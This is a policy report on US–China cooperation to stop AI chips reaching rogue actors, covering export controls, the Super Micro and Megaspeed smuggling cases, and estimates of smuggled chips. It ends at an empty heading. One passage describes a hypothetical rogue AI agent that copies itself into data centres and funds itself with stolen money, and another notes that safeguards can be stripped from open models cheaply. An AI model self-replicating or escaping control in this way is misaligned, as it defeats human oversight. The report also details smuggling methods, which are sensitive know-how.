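# Can the United States and China cooperate to keep AI chips from rogue actors?

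## What does it mean to keep AI chips from rogue actors?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, such as the H100, and the Chinese company Huawei designs a competing line called Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China, chiefly to keep them from strengthening China's armed forces. Both governments also say they fear what terrorists, criminals and other dangerous groups could do with advanced AI. Some American writers on security conclude that the two rivals share an interest in keeping the chips away from such "rogue actors", much as the nuclear powers track their uranium and plutonium.

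In practice, keeping AI chips from rogue actors would mean preventing diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. How hard this is depends a good deal on how many chips a user needs and how many intermediaries handle them.

### What the chips do

A large AI model is a neural network made up of many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the network processes huge quantities of text, images or other data. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations can be done at the same time, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes long before an ordinary processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw pictures on screens, are well suited to this. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024),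 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, date the present era of AI to researchers' first use of GPUs for training, around 2010 to 2012.

A single chip is far too slow to train a leading AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this threshold is fixed, while the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand of them would need under twelve days at their full rated speed, and perhaps a month in practice. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers pack them close together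 with fast links between them. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a commercial chatbot needs many chips mainly because so many people use it at once.

American regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000.

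### From designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other companies. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC did about 90 per cent of this contract work in 2020 for the finer generations of chip (10 nanometres and below), and Samsung of South Korea did the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Once the processor is made, packaging firms join it to its memory and test the result.

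*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes from there to the customer. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which mount them in complete machines. A few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply a much looser network of resellers, many of them small firms, and the resellers usually deal with the final customer. Most chips end up in a data centre, whose owner may use them or rent them out. Renting gives the customer what lawyers call remote access, which means using the chips over a network, so a company in one country can train a model on hardware that stays in another.

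Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the goods. A seller must ask questions if a transaction looks suspicious, and it may not protect itself by avoiding the information. Foreign resellers are also liable, since the American rules still apply to the goods abroad. But Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without a formal agreement with that company's government, because tracing requires access to company records and perhaps site visits.

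### Why chips looked controllable

Researchers focused on controlling chips largely because so few companies are at the top of this supply chain. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as the computing power that chips provide. Sastry and colleagues compared these four inputs and argued that computing power was the easiest to govern.

One reason was that large collections of chips are hard to hide. A data centre for training leading models can cover several football fields and draw over 100 megawatts, and by one estimate that the paper cites, only about 140 sites of that size existed in 2023. Satellite images can find most of them, although some might lie underground or inside other industrial buildings, and the images can't show which models run inside. Chips are also physical objects that only a limited number of people can use at once, and whoever holds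 them can disconnect everyone else. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, by contrast, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are easy to count and their performance is easy to measure, whereas nobody has a good measure of talent. Finally, a government that wants to influence the supply has only a handful of companies to deal with, and a newcomer would need years and billions of dollars to join them.

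On this basis, the paper listed many possible policies, including an international registry of who owns each chip and where it is. It also advised governments not to regulate small-scale computing. Its case for control therefore concerns industrial quantities of chips, and it is less clear how far that case applies to a terrorist group with a few dozen. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical because a few manufacturers dominate, and that this dominance is already ending.

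### The American and Chinese export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Whether an exporter must apply to BIS for a licence before shipping depends on the item, where it is going and who is buying it. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rules before November 2026 covered shipments to about 40 countries, and to anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

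Export controls also depend on the end user, the person or company that will hold the goods. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and bodies to which specified exports need a licence, and sellers check their customers against it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this method as weak because a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list.

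BIS also controls end uses, the purposes for which someone wants the goods. Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on what it knows or should have found out. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the newest rule, for instance, a data centre raises a "red flag" if it will not tell its supplier enough about its own customers, and the supplier must resolve this before going ahead. For some exports, BIS also carries out end-use checks, sending officers abroad to confirm that the declared user has the goods and is using them for the declared purpose.

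China's system is similar but newer. The Export Control Law, its first comprehensive statute on the subject, took effect on 1 December 2020. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers the controls on dual-use items, the term both countries use for civilian goods with military uses. It issues licences, requires certificates about end users and end uses, and can place foreign importers on its own control list. Regulations that took effect on 1 December 2024 replaced separate rules for nuclear, missile and biological items with a single framework. They also let MOFCOM add to a watch list importers who do not cooperate with its checks. MOFCOM also handles foreign governments' requests to check end users inside China, so American officers need its consent to visit a Chinese buyer.

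Under the Chinese law, the government can place an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years. An exporter must also apply for a licence, even for an unlisted item, if it knows or should know that someone may use the item for terrorist purposes. Beijing would therefore not need a new law to stop an Ascend chip from going to a terrorist group, but its officials might not find out in time.

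### Who counts as rogue

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The definition covers two kinds of actor that differ in almost every practical respect.

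Their example of a non-state group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. They fear that a similar group could now get step-by-step help from an AI model to build a far deadlier weapon or attack a power grid. Criminal gangs are also non-state rogue actors. The US also restricts such groups separately from its chip rules, through Treasury embargoes on named terrorists, terrorist organisations and drug traffickers, wherever they are.

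States under sanctions have more money and more patience, and they seldom buy in their own name. They use front companies, against which the weakness of the Entity List does the most harm. The American and Chinese governments also disagree about which of these states to sanction. China voted for the United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but Russia is under heavy American sanctions and no United Nations ones, and Beijing rejects sanctions that a single country or its allies impose on their own.

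Some recent writing also counts AI systems that act without anyone's authority as rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues treat these systems separately from terrorists, under the heading of loss of control, but prescribe nonproliferation for both. In their scenario, somebody releases a capable AI agent without safeguards, and the agent copies itself into scattered data centres and supports itself with stolen money. Export licences would do little about that directly, since the agent would rent or break into chips already installed rather than import them. Data centre operators would be best placed to notice.

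Chinese companies fit none of these descriptions, but they are the main target of the American chip controls. BIS wrote its October 2022 rules to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers for military modernisation, and a year later it tightened them and added 13 more organisations to the Entity List for their work on chips and AI, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, limits large-scale chip rentals in third countries by companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

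US export law distinguishes China from countries accused of supporting terrorism, but mostly treats them alike when it comes to buying AI chips. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, puts countries that the US government accuses of supporting terrorism or places under a unilateral embargo in group E. That group consists of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and does not include China. But the chip rules rely mainly on a different group, D:5, which is based on the State Department's list of arms embargoes and includes China along with Iran, North Korea and Russia.

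### Where the proposal came from

Proposals for international control of AI chips vary in strength. Ansari cites researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside an international AI agency. Hendrycks and colleagues call for less institution-building and are more explicit about China.

Their strategy has three parts. Great powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and go on competing in everything else. The goal for hardware, in the chapter on nonproliferation, is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and would report resales and relocations. Inspectors would check the chips on site against the declared inventory, tamper-evident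 cameras would monitor data centres between visits, and officials would confirm the destruction of chips that an owner declared obsolete. Chips could also report their approximate location and switch themselves off in a country where they were not allowed. The uranium comparison has limits, but in this strategy it serves mainly as a model for careful record-keeping.

*Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Washington worked with Moscow and with Beijing to limit weapons of mass destruction in order to protect itself. If Washington starts to treat chips like fissile material, the paper says, "it may likewise encourage China to do the same". The paper compares this with the American wish that Russia keep track of its nuclear material, because "no one gains from letting these capabilities slip into uncertain hands". It also mentions the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped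 to secure weapons material in Russia after the Soviet collapse. The paper gives a further reason to keep chips from rogue actors, which is that its proposed system of deterrence only works among a few governments that calculate rationally and would weaken if extremists or rogue regimes acquired large stocks of chips.

This claim is more modest than later summaries might suggest. The authors want China to guard its own chips, and they expect an American example and some urging to help. In that passage they do not propose a joint inspectorate or a shared registry, and they offer historical precedent as evidence without citing any Chinese official or document. They also leave a tension in their chapter unresolved, since their example of the smuggling that better enforcement would stop is a facility in Singapore that buys AI chips under a valid licence and then sends them illegally to China.

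## How are AI chips diverted, and who ends up with them?

Most known diversions begin with a sale that looks legal. A company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, declares that it will use them itself and takes delivery. Some weeks later the servers leave, usually for China.

### From the order to the data centre

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS, describes a case that The Information, an American technology news site, reported from interviews and procurement documents. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, so that the buyer would look local. He also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips temporarily, in case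 Nvidia inspected them. Nvidia did require an inspection because the order was so large, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research organisation Epoch AI. After some weeks the chips went on to the buyer in China.

After passing the Entity List check, the front company signs a false end-user statement, which declares who will use the goods and for what. This gives the exporter the paperwork it needs. Nvidia and the server builder often negotiate large orders directly with the buyer, but a smaller order can pass through several layers of distributors, and the two companies may never learn who the final buyer is.

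Routing chips through a transit country separates the declared buyer from the real one. Smugglers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong first and then over the border to Shenzhen. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) records that Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers in 2026 that were declared as computer components and bound for another Asian country. Since that single seizure was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments, public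 trade records evidently show only a small part of the traffic.

Most of the chips in these cases end up in data centres in China, where selling them is not illegal, according to Epoch AI. But some stay in Malaysia or Singapore, and Chinese customers rent them over a network. The United States generally permitted such rentals until its rule of November 2026, so a Malaysian data centre with many Chinese customers was not, by itself, evidence of diversion.

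### Why sellers seldom face penalties

Sellers benefit from the "knowledge" standard for resales and from a stricter test for criminal penalties, which requires prosecutors to show that the exporter broke the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate obvious warning signs.

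Grunewald and Fist conclude that exporters have an incentive to do minimal checking and otherwise to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. Nvidia disputes that it gains anything from smuggling, saying that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

Washington also has trouble reaching resellers abroad. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Justice Department needs an arrest and an extradition to put anyone on trial. The Singapore police say that their country does not enforce export controls that other governments impose unilaterally, although it does not condone companies that use Singapore to evade them. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people for allegedly misrepresenting where servers worth $390 million would end up. Fortune (2025) describes the charges as fraud. So lying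 on a supplier's end-user form may break local law even in a country that does not enforce the American rules.

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest smuggling case to reach an American court by April 2026 concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The account below comes mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The claims in it are allegations, and the law presumes all three men innocent.

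Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and then they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the Company-1 executives allegedly forged records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff.

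Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports, including one by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis for Reuters ("at least $2.5 billion"), have often given this as the amount smuggled. The Justice Department makes a smaller specific claim, that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. But it also alleges, in a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China.

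Prosecutors allege that the men also set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to show inspectors at the places where Company-1 was supposedly keeping its purchases. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later sent its own inspectors to a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Before the Commerce Department's visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies, then packed the dummies in Super Micro boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant is also accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

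Each man is charged with conspiring to violate the export control statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with two other conspiracy counts that carry up to five years each. By the time of the announcement, police had arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators. Prosecutors say the company's compliance staff were among the people deceived, a claim that has not yet been tested at trial.

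### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is less direct. It rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally lawful. The suspicion is that some of its chips physically went to China.

That suspicion rests largely on a gap between the number of GPUs Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia found. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China, but this does not prove the suspicion either.

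Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed but noted that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

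Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it claimed that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no illicit transfers, but none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had received no evidence that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had broken Malaysian law. The Singapore police were still investigating.

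American officials disagreed about whether to put the company on the Entity List. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* summarises reporting by Axios, whose sources said that White House and intelligence officials had pressed the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to act since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because a listing might worsen trade tensions with China. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, reportedly received a memorandum about Megaspeed in May 2026, before President Trump's trip to China. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, though the Commerce Department says that conversation never took place. If the sources are right about the trade talks, an enforcement decision about one company had become part of US negotiations with China.

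In October The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, and that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China calls the accusation groundless. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, which cites CNN, officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy.

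EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the Justice Department did not allege any wrongdoing by Nvidia in its public statement. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia influenced the investigation.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, the day Huang returned as chief executive and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. It also added six connected companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred.

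One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

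Specialists disagree about how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so Megaspeed would need a licence anyway, and BIS would now refuse it by default. In that case, the omission of Footnote 4 matters mainly for weaker chips.

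### How many chips?

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips from scattered reports because nobody has counted them. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024. In a June 2025 working paper, they raised their estimate for 2024 to about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If 140,000 is right, smuggled chips provided roughly a tenth of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year.

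Grunewald and Fist broke smuggling into quantities they could partly estimate from news reports, such as how many dealers sell banned chips and how many chips each sells in a year. They assigned a range to each quantity, multiplied them, and weighted the results for two smuggling pathways. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They warn that some of the listings are probably fakes and that the largest sales would not appear online.

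Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so that a faster chip counts as more than one, and concludes that smugglers had brought about 660,000 into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch approached the number from two sides:

- For diversion, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it for smuggling that nobody had discovered.
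- For resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, much as Grunewald and Fist had, then added something for chips that bypass dealers.

Each simulation repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain quantities, which produced a range of possible totals. The median total was about 530,000 for the estimate based on diversion and 700,000 for the one based on resale.

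Epoch AI also compares its results with those of Grunewald and Fist and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | H100-equivalents by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
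| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three sets of figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's number for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of their model of the Chinese market. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the number of dealers or how many chips each one sells, the mistake carries over to the other two sets.

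The total also depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter has been detected, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The estimate also starts from only a few alleged cases. Two of them, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 in Epoch's table of diversion cases. The Megaspeed number is the gap between imports and inventory, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

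Customs data offer a separate check on smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese ones. But customs offices often record the same goods differently, especially when the goods pass through a third place such as Hong Kong. It seems safe to say that smugglers have moved at least tens of thousands of chips into China, and probably several hundred thousand. The exact median estimate is much less certain.

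### The final users

The known buyers in China are mostly ordinary companies and research institutions. The order for 2,400 H100s came from a maker of electrical appliances. One dealer told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, through little-known suppliers and as part of larger contracts. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, so sales to them are among those Washington is trying to prevent, even though the quantities are small.

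Russia is a second documented destination. Washington would count it as a rogue actor, but Beijing would not. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Other American chips have reached Russia through China and Hong Kong.

None of the cases described here ends with chips reaching Iran, North Korea, a terrorist group or a criminal gang that wanted them for its own use. This is only weak evidence that such actors have no AI chips, because Epoch, C4ADS, and Grunewald and Fist were all studying chips on their way to China. Gerut (2026) recalls in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that Super Micro had earlier trouble with export rules in connection with Iran, but that does not show that AI chips went there.

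A group that needed only a few chips would also be hard to spot. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China, many of which sold a few dozen a month. One case in Epoch AI's table involves a college student and six A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In principle, a dangerous group with money and a plausible front company could buy from the same distributors. For now, though, Chinese customers have the most obvious reason to keep this trade going, which makes it awkward for Washington to ask Beijing to help suppress it.

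### What BIS has to work with

BIS has few people for the job. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025, only one of whom was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Both the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases ran through that officer's region. The agency reportedly had two Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. It therefore leaves most of the screening to exporters and also relies on other governments. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune reported.

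BIS's budget is small compared with the trade. The agency had $191 million for everything it does in 2025, and $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. Company-1 allegedly bought servers worth about 13 times the agency's total annual budget, and Megaspeed imported hardware worth about 24 times that budget. Grunewald and Fist calculate that chip smugglers can probably spend over 15 times as much on their operations as BIS can on enforcing the chip controls.

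The Trump administration requested $313 million for BIS for fiscal year 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the larger sum would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is outdated. More money could pay for officers in Kuala Lumpur or for better software, but it would not let BIS follow a server into China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what the agency may investigate.

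## Would controlling chips stop the actors both governments fear?

Chip controls can stop only those who need more chips than they can quietly buy or rent. A government needs tens of thousands of chips to train its own leading AI model. A small group running a model someone else has trained may need eight, which fit in a single server, and an ordinary desktop computer is enough for weaker models.

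Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt the most advanced AI development. The gap matters here because a terrorist group has little reason to train a large model of its own.

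### What a few chips can run

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. The best of these models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold such a model, and one server can hold a compressed version that stores each parameter in fewer bits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which many criminal gangs could afford.

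*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of how well these models carry out computer attacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) released four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It stalled after roughly the eleventh step, about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older had got. Each attempt cost an estimated $46. Nobody defended the simulated network, so a real one would probably be harder to break into.

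The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, reached a similar result on GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattacks. It also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, though this doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone build a weapon. In its full assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

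Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Some harmful uses don't need a controlled chip. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much computing a person would need to repeat past disinformation campaigns, email frauds, voice-cloning scams and faked images with AI. He measured the computing needed to generate each type of text, sound and picture on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and ran simulations to allow for uncertainty about the size of each campaign. By his estimates, one V100 or one high-end Apple computer could handle most of the campaigns, and ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand,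 could handle all of them. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for all the campaigns, but he expects that they soon will be.

### What 750 chips can train

The November 2026 US rule on chip rentals applies above 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would cost around $23 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, which a rich criminal organisation or a poor state could afford.

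The number of operations available for training is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds:

750 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The second figure is for a 90-day run and uses a more exact estimate of the H100's TPP, 15,832. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* takes this estimate from a Georgetown University research centre. The factor of 0.4 assumes that the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

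Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The 750 chips could do about a ninth of that in three months. Epoch's estimates for newer models are much higher. Its estimate for GPT-5 is about 29 times what the chips could do in that time, and its estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is over 200 times, though Epoch labels both figures speculative.

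Some of the assumptions favor the owner of the chips. The calculation leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments, and it assumes skilled engineers and fast links between the chips. Other assumptions are too strict, because an H100 can work up to twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and the owner could keep going after 90 days. But even a full year at the same rate would provide only 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of GPT-4's total.

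The comparison with GPT-4 is also misleading because developers keep finding methods that need less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a ninefold gap closes in two years, so by early 2025 the 750 chips could in principle have trained a model as good as the original GPT-4.

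Existing models support this. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scores about 146 on Epoch's index of overall ability, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The table shows what different numbers of H100s could do under the assumptions above, plus the assumption that a large open-weight model takes eight to sixteen chips to run.

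| H100s | Operations in 90 days | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3.2's training | Copies of a large open-weight model running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 × 10²² | 42 years | 1, if compressed |
| 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 5½ months | about 45 to 95 |
| 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 1,250 to 2,500 |

The last row is close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵). The middle row probably understates how hard training is, since DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in the world and Chinese developers may have trained their models partly on the answers of larger American ones. This practice, called distillation, lets developers benefit from computing that somebody else paid for.

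Ansari reports that fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little further on new examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it originally. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, the 750 chips could do 1 per cent of the original computing in under two days. Eight chips would need up to five months, but many fine-tuning jobs are much smaller. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that people who have a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards with very little computing.

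A fixed threshold therefore becomes less useful every year. According to Transformer, the American officials who drafted the January 2025 chip rule worried that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make it significantly easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Training such a model on 750 H100s would have taken nearly 11 years with the methods of the time. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, the same chips could now train an equally capable model in about 14 months.

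The same improvements help the leading companies, so the owner of 750 chips stays behind them. Whether that matters depends on the threat. In computer attacks, defenders with better models can find and repair weaknesses first, and AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A group that wants help with a biological weapon only needs a model good enough for that purpose, even if others have better ones.

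### Getting the capability without owning the chips

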